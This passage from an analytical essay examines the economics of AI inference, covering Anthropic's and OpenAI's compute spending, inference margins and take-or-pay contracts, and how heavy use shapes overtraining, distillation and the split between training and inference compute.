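Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Its computing and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that the cost of revenue was $2.4 billion, 135% more than a year earlier. Even if all of that was spent on computing, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the computing expense. The $9.7 billion for R&D probably includes salaries, because it exceeds Anthropic's entire computing expense,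 although Kahn describes it as computing too.

A year earlier, inference for customers was probably more than a third of Anthropic's spending on computing. Cost of revenue rose 135% to $2.4 billion, which implies that it was about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in those months was $1.16 billion, and Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that Anthropic earned about 40 cents per dollar of computing in early 2025. Its computing therefore cost at most about $2.9 billion, and $1 billion is 35% of that. Anthropic's spending on inference for customers more than doubled in a year, but its spending on all other computing grew even faster.

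For these two companies, then, most spending still goes on R&D, which a developer can spread over more tokens by serving more people.

### What counts as inference

The accounts sort costs by purpose rather than by how the chips are used, and much of the cost listed under R&D is for inference, or running a trained model.

Reinforcement learning is the largest example, because the model's attempts at a task are ordinary decode. Writing them takes 2N FLOP per token, as serving does, and learning from them takes 6N. Suppose the chips reach 10% of their peak speed when writing and 25% when learning. The time for each token is then proportional to

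writing: 2/0.10 = 20  
learning: 6/0.25 = 24

Writing the attempts takes 45% of the time, or 63% if the developer discards half of them because there is nothing to learn from them.

Developers also run inference when they generate synthetic data and when their own staff use AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Growth at that rate can't last, since it would multiply the spending by about 4,000 in a year. While it lasts, it moves computing from experiments to inference without changing the R&D total.

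The cost of serving free users is harder to classify. They use the same replicas as paying customers but bring in no revenue, so a company may treat this cost as marketing. OpenAI's published figures don't show where it records the cost. They do show that it paid Microsoft, its main supplier of computing, $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion for R&D, $6.05 billion for cost of revenue and $527 million for sales and marketing. If OpenAI recorded free users' inference on Microsoft's chips as marketing, counting it as inference would raise inference's share of the Microsoft bill by only three percentage points. Some of the cost of serving free users may also be in the R&D charge or in payments to other suppliers.

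A simple formula shows how much the definition matters. Let s be the share of computing that serves paying customers, and r the fraction of the remaining computing that also consists of running trained models. Then

inference share = s + r(1 − s)

The first row of the table uses the narrow definition, with r set to zero. The other two rows use the broad definition with different guesses for r, which neither company publishes.

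| What counts as inference | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, 2025 | Anthropic's computing, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers only | 35% | 27% |
| Also a quarter of the rest | 51% | 45% |
| Also half of the rest | 68% | 63% |

Under the broad definition, inference exceeds half of the total when r is above 23% at OpenAI or 32% at Anthropic. If half of the remaining computing is reinforcement learning, and 45% of that is generating text, r is about 23% before counting synthetic data, agents or free users. So inference may well be the larger use of chips at both companies, although most of their money goes to R&D. These figures are approximate because the payments recorded as cost of revenue may include charges other than computing.

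Chip counts give a somewhat higher share for OpenAI. Epoch AI's figures imply that the company had an average of around a million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Denain and colleagues assumed that about half of them, 480,000, did inference. In 2024, serving customers took at most about a third of OpenAI's computing, because the company's whole cost of revenue was only about half of what it spent on computing for R&D. These estimates are less certain than audited accounts, and they suggest a faster shift towards inference than the payments to Microsoft do, perhaps because they include free users.

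The share of a developer's chips used for inference depends partly on which chips are counted as its own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own clouds and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether the chips running these models count as the developer's, because the developer earns a smaller share of the revenue and may be unable to move the chips to research. Including them raises the inference share, since they only serve customers.

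### Whether developers sell inference at a profit

Anthropic reports its revenue per dollar of computing, which it calls compute efficiency. This reached $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The computing in this ratio includes research, so it isn't the margin on inference. The first half's cost of revenue gives a much higher margin:

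(16.3 − 2.4) / 16.3 = 85%

This is probably the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. It means customers paid almost seven times what Anthropic recorded as the cost of serving them.

Critics distrust such figures because they depend on how a company classifies its costs. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, accused Anthropic of telling journalists it was profitable, based on accounting methods it wouldn't define, while avoiding the claim in writing. He wrote in September, when only parts of the prospectus had leaked. The public version did put the claim in writing, reporting an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter.

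His concern about classification is still worth testing. Suppose Anthropic had recorded far too little as cost of revenue. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was 1.8 times its entire computing expense, so customers would have paid more than the chips cost even if every chip had served them and none had done research. Some inference on partners' clouds may not appear in that expense, but Anthropic's operating costs of every kind came to $17.0 billion, only 4% more than its revenue. A loss on inference is very hard to reconcile with those totals.

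The same test doesn't work for OpenAI, because its payments to Microsoft alone exceeded its revenue in 2025. Its margin that year, based on its cost of revenue, was 43%, up from 28% in 2024. If OpenAI had spent its whole sales and marketing budget on inference for free users, it would have lost about $160 million on serving everyone, or roughly 1% of revenue. That budget also covers advertising and salespeople, so the share spent on free users must be smaller. OpenAI therefore almost certainly made money on paying customers, and probably on all its users together, unless it recorded a large amount of their inference as R&D.

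Earlier figures gave the critics a stronger case. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about 88 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue, leaving a margin of 12%. A year later it spent 15 cents. Cheaper inference, a shift towards customers who pay more per token, and a change in how the company classifies its costs could each have contributed to the drop, but the published totals don't show how much.

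According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Most plans charge a flat fee of between $20 and $200 a month, so subscribers who use their full allowance may be unprofitable even though the business as a whole isn't.

Zitron's main concern about OpenAI is the size of its losses, but it could have these losses and still profit on inference. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $20.9 billion, slightly more than its R&D budget of $19.2 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported much larger net losses, but these are a poor measure of the cost of running models. Anthropic lost more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes to the company's rising value. It had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules count an increase in the notes' value as a loss.

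### Demand is growing faster than computing

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. Its computing expense rose 4.3-fold, from $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. The table shows the last three quarters. The computing expenses for the first two are calculated from the half-year total and the ratio for the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
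|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's computing expense grew by 78% in the third quarter, while its revenue grew by 47%. The company had run short of capacity and bought more at short notice. It spent $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's computing expense, on short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than multi-year ones. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that these contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations were the main reasons for the quarter's operating loss.

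Price cuts, through new model versions and discounts, also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so extra use must have added about $6 billion. The cuts were small compared with the growth in demand, but a developer that was selling all the tokens it could produce would have little reason to lower its prices, so competitors probably forced some of the cuts.

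By rough estimates, industry-wide demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold a year and computing supply about 3.4-fold. If the computing needed per token stayed constant, demand would outgrow supply by a factor of 2.9 every year. A developer could fill part of the gap by moving chips from research to inference. But if its chips are split evenly between the two, moving all of them to inference would only double its inference capacity, which would cover less than a year of the difference in growth and leave no chips for developing the next model.

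Most of the gap therefore has to close in other ways. Newer hardware helps, since the capacity for agent work that Li measured grew 4.6-fold in a year. Models and serving software are also improving. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the year to June 2026 while its cost of revenue grew only 2.35-fold, so large gains in revenue per unit of serving cost are possible. If these improvements aren't enough, prices must rise or some demand will go unmet.

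Growth in supply will also become harder to pay for. Even with performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, increasing computing 3.4-fold in a year requires about 2.3 times as much spending. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If it grew 2.3-fold each year, it would pass $5 trillion within two years.

These growth rates don't determine how inference's share will change, because demand for research computing is also rising quickly. Consultancies' forecasts that inference will take most AI computing by a given year deserve little weight. Changing the definition can move the figure for OpenAI in 2025 from 35% to 68%, and the forecasters don't have the internal records needed to determine r. Many of these forecasts also cover every AI chip in the world. According to Epoch AI, most of those chips probably aren't used for frontier AI, so a correct forecast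 for the whole market could still be wrong for the companies that train leading models. The direction of change is also uncertain, since the share of paid inference recently rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic.

### Long contracts make serving a fixed cost

The earlier formulas assumed that a developer pays the cost of serving a token, c, only when it serves one. That is true for a developer that rents chips by the hour and returns them when demand falls. But Anthropic and its competitors reserve most of their chips years ahead, often under take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

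Suppose a developer reserves 100 racks at $144 an hour each, or $14,400 an hour in total. If each rack produces 400,000 tokens per second, the realistic speed for Kimi K2.6, the racks produce 144 billion tokens an hour at an average cost of 10 cents per million. If demand falls by half, the developer still pays $14,400 an hour, so the average cost doubles to 20 cents. But serving one more token costs almost nothing, because the chips are already reserved.

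Write K for the committed payments over some period, and let F and Q cover the same period. Then

average cost per token = (F + K)/Q + c′

Here c′ is the remaining marginal cost, which is close to zero as long as the reserved chips have room. When they are full, c′ rises to the price of extra capacity at short notice. If short-term racks cost twice as much as reserved ones, each additional million tokens in the example costs 20 cents, while the average is still 10 cents. Anthropic was in this position in the third quarter of 2026, so its marginal cost was probably above its average cost of serving.

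The contracts are very large compared with current spending. Anthropic's commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half of the total before 2031. The rest is due as late as 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

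The $69.8 billion is 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at the third quarter's rate. To keep earning $1.72 of revenue per dollar of computing, Anthropic would need about $120 billion in those twelve months, 50% more than the $80 billion annual rate that Sacra estimates it had reached by the end of October. The comparison is approximate because lease payments don't always fall in the same year as the expense in the accounts.

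Anthropic's customers have made no similar commitment. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted future revenue, equal to a fifth of the payments it owed over the following year. But it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover those payments twice.

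Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering cheaper tokens to customers who agree to a minimum spend over several years, which passes part of the fixed cost on to them. The company also plans to replace short-term contracts with its own dedicated data centres. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. The dedicated data centres should lower the cost of each token when the chips are busy, but they increase what Anthropic owes if the chips aren't.

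If demand fell short, prices could drop sharply. A developer with idle chips gains from any sale priced above c′, even if the price doesn't cover K or F. Several developers with spare capacity could therefore push each other's prices below average cost, as airlines do when they sell empty seats. Inference would then look unprofitable in the accounts, although turning customers away would lose even more money.

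The headline totals include spending that can be cancelled. Tully calculates that about 70% of the $630 billion in Anthropic's contracts is non-cancellable. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). The payments would total about $45 billion over three years, but Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. SpaceX can also withdraw the chips with the same notice, which would be a serious problem for a developer with no spare capacity elsewhere.

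A developer can also use idle inference chips for research, as DeepSeek did at night. It should then not sell tokens for less than the experiments it could run instead are worth to it. This limits how far prices fall for companies with plenty of research to run. The limit doesn't apply to a cloud provider that only serves other companies' models, and it is weaker for chips that are good at decode but poorly connected for training.

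## How does heavy use change which model to train?

A developer that expects heavy use can spread its training cost over many tokens. It can also train a model that costs more to develop but less to run. Spending on training and spending on inference can substitute for each other to some extent, so the more tokens a model will serve, the more it is worth spending on training to make each token cheaper.

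### Training a smaller model for longer

The simplest way to do this is to train a smaller model on more text, which is called overtraining. A formula that DeepMind published in 2022, fitted to more than 400 training runs, gives an idea of how much more text the smaller model needs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. DeepMind used this work to choose the best model size for a given amount of training compute. The resulting model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and outperformed much larger ones such as GPT-3. The work gave developers a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight.

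The Chinchilla rule ignores the compute a model uses after training. Over its lifetime, a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, takes about 6ND + 2NQ FLOP, where Q is the number of tokens it serves. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) looked for the N and D that minimise this sum at a fixed loss in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. A smaller N reduces the compute needed for each served token but requires a larger D. The extra training happens only once, while the saving grows with Q.

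Raising N by 1% adds 1% to both terms of the sum, and raising D by 1% adds 1% to the first term only. At the cheapest point, the ratio of these two costs equals the ratio of the improvements in loss that they bring. With DeepMind's figures, that gives

1 + Q/(3D) = 1.2 × D^0.28 / N^0.34

As Q grows, the left side of the equation grows, so D has to rise relative to N. The table gives the solutions for a model as good as one with 30 billion weights trained on the best amount of text for that size. By the formula, that amount is 91 tokens per weight, well above the rule of thumb.

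| Tokens served | Weights | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving over the model's life | Training's share of lifetime compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 billion | 2.7 trillion | 4.9 × 10²³ | – | 100% |
| 1 trillion | 26 billion | 3.2 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1% | 91% |
| 10 trillion | 16 billion | 6.0 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 18% | 64% |
| 100 trillion | 8.8 billion | 20 trillion | 10.6 × 10²³ | 57% | 38% |

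At 10 trillion tokens, 17% more training compute saves 18% overall. Sardana and colleagues report a larger saving of 28% for this case, with a model of 13.6 billion weights, but their figures match the formula at about 18 trillion tokens rather than 10 trillion.

The model in the last row would be trained on 2,300 tokens per weight, far more than in DeepMind's runs. To find out whether models still learn at such ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion weights. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per weight. But a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra text helped, so the 57% is probably too high.

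By the formula, a model with fewer than 2.9 billion weights could also never match the one in the table, however much text it was trained on. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that the practical limit is about 30% of the Chinchilla size, which the model in the last row has already reached. It also cites a finding that very small models never learn rare, complex tasks because common ones use up their capacity. Two models with the same average loss may therefore differ on the hardest tasks.

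Leading models serve more tokens than any row of the table. In his Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope estimated how far developers should overtrain them. He assumed that a developer spends about equally on pre-training (general training on text), reinforcement learning and inference. A served token takes a third as much arithmetic as a training token, but he guessed that chips are only about 30% as efficient when serving, so equal spending means roughly equal numbers of tokens. A model that handles 50 million tokens per second for two months serves around 200 trillion, and would be trained on about as many. If it uses 100 billion weights per token, the Chinchilla rule of thumb gives only 2 trillion training tokens, a hundredth of that amount.

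Pope's inputs are guesses, and he warns of large error bars. Still, minimizing total cost without assuming equal spending gives almost the same answer. With his inputs, including the lower efficiency of serving, the result is about 190 trillion training tokens. The factor of 100 is less certain because it depends on the baseline. By DeepMind's formula, a model of this size with no users should train on about 12 trillion tokens, so the overtraining would be 16-fold.

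Developers have moved toward smaller models trained on more data. Ruiloba Portilla found that the ratio of models' sizes to the Chinchilla optimum for their training compute had fallen by about 42% a year.

Overtraining is even more worthwhile if the model makes several attempts at each question. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, gave small models equal budgets for training and for inference. The inference budget allowed 27 attempts by a model with 37 million weights, but only one by a model with 901 million. On simple reasoning questions, the smaller model solved 57.9% and the larger one 18.4%. Further training on particular tasks reduced the best amount of overtraining somewhat, but not to the Chinchilla level. All the models had fewer than a billion weights. A question counted as solved if any attempt was right, so the smaller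 model's advantage is useful only when someone can easily tell which answer is correct.

### Distilling a large model into a small one

A developer can use distillation to make a version of its model that is cheaper to run. The large model, or teacher, writes answers, and a smaller model, the student, trains on them. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that distillation beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will train many students, but only up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. If a developer has no teacher and needs only one student, training the student directly is better.

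The teacher is thus another fixed cost that many users can share. DeepSeek made students from R1, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a difficult science exam.

| Model | Weights used per token | Arithmetic per token, relative to R1 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 100% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
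| 32B student | 32 billion | 86% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 38% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 19% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 4% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-weight student saves little arithmetic, but R1 has 671 billion weights in total, so the student needs only a twentieth of the memory.

Distillation can quickly save more compute than it uses. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Generating them takes R1 about 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the 7-billion-weight student on them takes 1.7 × 10²⁰. Each token that the student serves in R1's place saves 60 billion FLOP, so the developer recovers the compute after about 8 billion tokens. A service that handles a million tokens per second reaches that total in a little over two hours. This excludes the compute used to train R1 and the Qwen model that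 the student is built from, since both already existed.

The student is a worse model than its teacher, though, and benchmarks may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often recall facts poorly, although human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. It considers it unlikely that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

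### Why twice the chips can give four times the output

Other techniques, such as making several attempts at a question or letting a model reason at length before it answers, instead use more compute for inference to reduce the compute needed for training. In 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI used this tradeoff to show that training a model once and serving many copies creates increasing returns to scale.

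Let T be the compute spent on training, I the compute spent on inference, and f(T, I) the useful output. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions. Running twice as many copies of the same model doubles output, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g. A developer can also divide its training compute by any factor x and keep the same output by multiplying inference by x^c:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

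Here c is an exponent, unlike in the cost formulas, where it was the marginal cost of a token. If c is 1, a tenth of the training requires ten times the inference. Setting x equal to T gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c), and by the first assumption this is a constant times I × T^c. So

output ∝ I × T^c

With twice as many chips, a developer can double both T and I, which multiplies output by 2 × 2^c. If c is 1, output quadruples. One doubling comes from running twice as many copies, and the other from each copy getting twice as much done with its compute.

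Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate how strong these increasing returns could be with an imaginary economy in which AI systems make chips and use all of them. Each time the stock of chips doubles, accumulated training doubles too, and the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^c, so growth keeps accelerating. The example assumes that chips never wear out and that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers, which Erdil and Besiroglu call unrealistic.

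### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can afford a total of C = T + I and wants the most output. Moving a small amount of compute from inference to training raises output by a fraction c/T for each unit moved and lowers it by a fraction 1/I. At the best split the two are equal, so T = cI, and

training's share = c/(1 + c)

This is half when c is 1. It doesn't depend on C, so a developer whose budget grows a hundredfold should spend a hundred times as much on each.

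If the exchange applies to the whole $5 billion development cost of the model in the break-even example, with c equal to 1, a hundred times as much use justifies spending ten times as much on development. At 10 quadrillion tokens and $2 per million, serving that model costs $20 billion, for a total of $25 billion. The developer could instead spend $10 billion on development and cut the cost of serving to $10 billion, saving $5 billion. At 100 trillion tokens, serving the original model costs only $200 million, and the developer would do better to spend $1 billion on development and let serving rise to $1 billion.

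Erdil had reached the same formula earlier by a different route in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. He asked how to reach a given performance with the least compute. A developer that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could instead spend 10 on each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. He started by noticing that OpenAI's figures implied nearly equal compute for training and inference. Sam Altman had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A typical model trained on around 10 trillion tokens, each needing three times as much compute as a generated token. Dario Amodei also expects the industry to settle at roughly an even split, with a gross margin of about 75% on inference, according to SmarterX. If training and inference were a developer's only costs, an even split would require a margin of 50%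 to break even.

The value of c depends on the technique. In Epoch AI's article, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate how much each technique can vary training and inference compute. The last two columns follow from those ranges.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Implied c | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 | 37% |
| Tree search in game-playing models | 40-fold | 40-fold | 1.0 | 50% |
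| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 1.45 | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 67% |

More recent data point to similar values. Ruiloba Portilla reports that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 raises inference compute by a factor of about 25, which makes c 1.4. His token counts for one science exam imply a slightly lower value. To score 70%, models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, which makes c 1.16. Models with less training are usually smaller, so each token also takes less arithmetic. If size grows with the square root of training compute, c drops to about 0.7. As c rises from 0.7 to 1.4, training's best share rises only from 40% to 58%.

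### Does inference ever crowd out training?

If the training cost is fixed, inference makes up a growing share of the total cost as use grows. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, inference's share does not grow, because heavier use makes it worthwhile to spend more on training too. This result holds only if c stays the same regardless of how much the developer has already spent on training.

If a developer relies on overtraining alone, c doesn't stay constant as use grows. In the table of model sizes, training's share of lifetime compute falls from 91% to 38% as use rises from 1 trillion to 100 trillion tokens. At 1 quadrillion tokens it would be about 21%, and the model would need 16,000 training tokens per weight, more than in any of the studies above. Each further cut in size requires more extra text than the last. To keep training's share steady, a developer has to keep finding other ways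 to use extra training to reduce inference compute, such as distillation.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that developers can trade training compute for inference compute only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten. They argue that a developer who increases both together never needs an extreme ratio of one to the other. But they expect even this approach to fail eventually, because every product takes some minimum amount of compute. Nobody can produce a token with less than one FLOP, for example. Beyond some amount of training, a model stops getting meaningfully better at a given task, and all further growth has to come from inference. Developers have probably already passed that point for correcting spelling, but probably not for scientific research, so which model to train depends on what customers use it for.

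Two of the model's other simplifications do not affect the best split of the budget between training and inference. A FLOP of inference costs more than a FLOP of training, because chips are less efficient during decode, but this changes only how many FLOP each dollar buys. Falling prices for AI output would shrink the budget worth spending without favouring either use. The best share for training does rise, however, if a second million copies adds less than the first because the copies have trouble dividing up the work. If output were proportional to the square root of I, and c were 1, that share would be two thirds.

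Uncertainty, however, is a reason to train less. A developer chooses a model's size before it knows the demand, and Pope points out that it may discard the model if it proves uncompetitive. It should therefore plan to serve fewer tokens than it hopes to. Epoch AI adds that compute bought later is cheaper, which favours spending on inference rather than training.

The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic can't settle the matter. Inference's share of compute at the two companies ranges from about a quarter to two thirds, depending on what counts as inference, and that range fits values of c from 0.5 to 2.7. Most of the remaining compute also goes to experiments, which the model leaves out. The evidence supports a weaker claim than "never", which is that neither training nor inference should exceed the other by a factor of ten while better training still makes the work that customers want cheaper.

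### Models that reason before they answer

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which raises the marginal cost of each answer. If tokens cost $2 per million, an answer that takes 30,000 tokens costs 6 cents, compared with 0.2 cents for one that takes 1,000. A service that gives a billion answers a day would spend $60 million a day instead of $2 million. Adding users spreads the training cost over more answers, but each answer still costs 6 cents to generate.

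Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that most future gains from reinforcement learning will carry such a cost. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Later charts for o3 and GPT-5 fit the same pattern.

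Reinforcement learning was good value at first because developers started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raised the total training cost by only about a tenth and gave the same benefit as tripling the tokens in every answer. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord concluded that developers would have to get further gains mostly from longer reasoning, whose cost recurs with every use and "can't be made up in volume".

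Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this. It accepts that adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference. It also accepts that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs, and that serving more users doesn't spread the cost of those outputs.

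Its main objection is that the cost of a given ability falls quickly. To answer about 27% of the questions in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, o4-mini needed around 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that such costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold per year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range across several types of benchmark. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

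Epoch AI also considers the 10,000 figure weakly supported. Ord read it from a few points on charts whose axes had no absolute numbers, and better methods can change how much performance improves with compute. In one study, at much smaller scale, an improved reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from additional compute as an older one. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning for o1 and o3, since it was still a small part of their cost.

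Even if Ord's rates are right, developers should keep increasing both reinforcement learning and inference as use grows. At those rates, ten times as much reinforcement learning replaces about three times as much inference, so c is 0.5 and a developer should spend half as much on reinforcement learning as on inference. For pre-training, Ord cites estimates that 100 times as much replaces 1,000 times as much inference, so c is 1.5. If all three rates held at once, the best budget would be half pre-training, a third inference and a sixth reinforcement learning, which isn't far from Pope's equal thirds.

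Epoch AI makes the stronger case about how long any one task stays expensive. Part of the decline in cost per task comes from the exchange described above, since developers pay for training that produces smaller models and shorter reasoning. The decline may slow, because very small models may never become good general agents and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. But today's tasks would stay expensive only if costs fell much more slowly than they have so far.

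Ord's concern still applies to the newest tasks. In another essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that the well-known charts of how long a task AI agents can complete leave out what the work costs. A customer who always wants the hardest work models can do pays for long reasoning every year, even as last year's tasks become cheap. If the cost of a given amount of reasoning falls tenfold in a year and the customer moves on to tasks that need ten times as much reasoning, the bill stays the same.

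## When does a second, different model pay?

A developer could train two models instead of one, perhaps one for programmers and another for everyone else. The second model adds its own training cost and divides the traffic, so fewer requests share the cost of each reading of the weights. Dividing the traffic can be ruinously expensive for a small service, but it adds very little cost for the largest services, where the decision depends mainly on the cost of training.

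### Dividing the traffic

On an ideal rack serving Kimi K2.6, a batch of b requests the size of the contract summary takes the larger of 869 + 0.5b and 1.5b milliseconds. If the operator divides those requests evenly among M different models of the same size, the chips have to read M sets of weights, and the total rack time becomes

time = max(869M + 0.5b, 1.5b)

With 870 requests, this is 1.3 seconds for one model and 2.2 seconds for two, so each token costs 67% more with two models. The table gives the cost of serving the same requests with several models, relative to the cost with one.

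| Requests in progress | Two models | Ten models | A hundred models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | 1.7 times | 7 times | up to 67 times |
| 8,700 | no change | no change | 7 times |
| 87,000 | no change | no change | no change |

The figure of 67 is an upper limit because a batch of eight or nine requests would need only some of each model's experts.

The extra cost disappears once each model has 870 requests of its own, the critical batch size for requests of this shape. A service with 87,000 requests in progress needs a hundred racks whichever models it runs. Each rack already stores and reads its own copy of the weights, so making the copies identical saves no memory or bandwidth.

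### How much traffic a model needs

A batch can't be larger than the number of requests the model has at that moment. Erdil includes this limit in his cost curves by requiring that the batch size times the speed each user receives not exceed total demand for the model, in tokens per second. A model with demand of 10,000 output tokens per second can run batches of up to 200 if each user gets 50 tokens per second, but only up to 100 if each user gets 100. Dividing traffic between models is therefore more expensive for a provider that sells fast answers.

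The traffic needed to keep a replica fully busy also depends on the replica's size and the length of the requests. The table uses Epoch AI's realistic speed of 400,000 output tokens per second for a rack, with 1,000 output tokens per request. The last row assumes that eight chips produce a ninth as many tokens per second as 72 chips.

| Replica | Input tokens per request | Requests per day to fill it |
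|---|---|---|
| 72-chip rack | 8,000 | 35 million |
| 72-chip rack | 25,000 | 10 million |
| 72-chip rack | 128,000 | 900,000 |
| Eight-chip server | 8,000 | 3.8 million |

Eight chips have enough memory for Kimi K2.6's weights and 870 KV caches, and at this output each user would get about 50 tokens per second. The last row may be optimistic, because each chip tends to produce less in a small group than in a rack, at least for agent work.

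At $2 per chip-hour, a rack costs about $1.3 million a year and an eight-chip server about $140,000. A developer that would spend more than this on serving a model can fill a replica. Leading models probably need more hardware, since Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. Even a model that needed ten racks would reach full efficiency at $13 million of serving a year, while the final training run of a leading model costs hundreds of millions.

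Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks by the end of 2025. In principle, each rack could hold different weights and run a full batch, for a total of 23 million requests in progress. The hardware would do the same work at the same cost as if every rack ran the same model.

There wasn't enough demand to fill all the racks, however. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together processed about 5 billion input and output tokens per second in early 2026. At 9,000 tokens per request, a rack at the realistic speed handles 3.6 million tokens per second, so the world's traffic would fill about 1,400 racks. Google alone, at 1.2 billion tokens per second, would fill about 330. Larger models or longer contexts would need more racks, and demand has been growing about tenfold a year. Batching would therefore have allowed hundreds of different models of this size, or even a thousand, but not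 a different one for every rack.

### Rarely used models at Alibaba

Real traffic is divided very unevenly among models. Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio marketplace offers customers thousands of models. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 167.6 million requests to 779 of them, which ran on about 30,000 GPUs.

| | Models | Share of requests | Share of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
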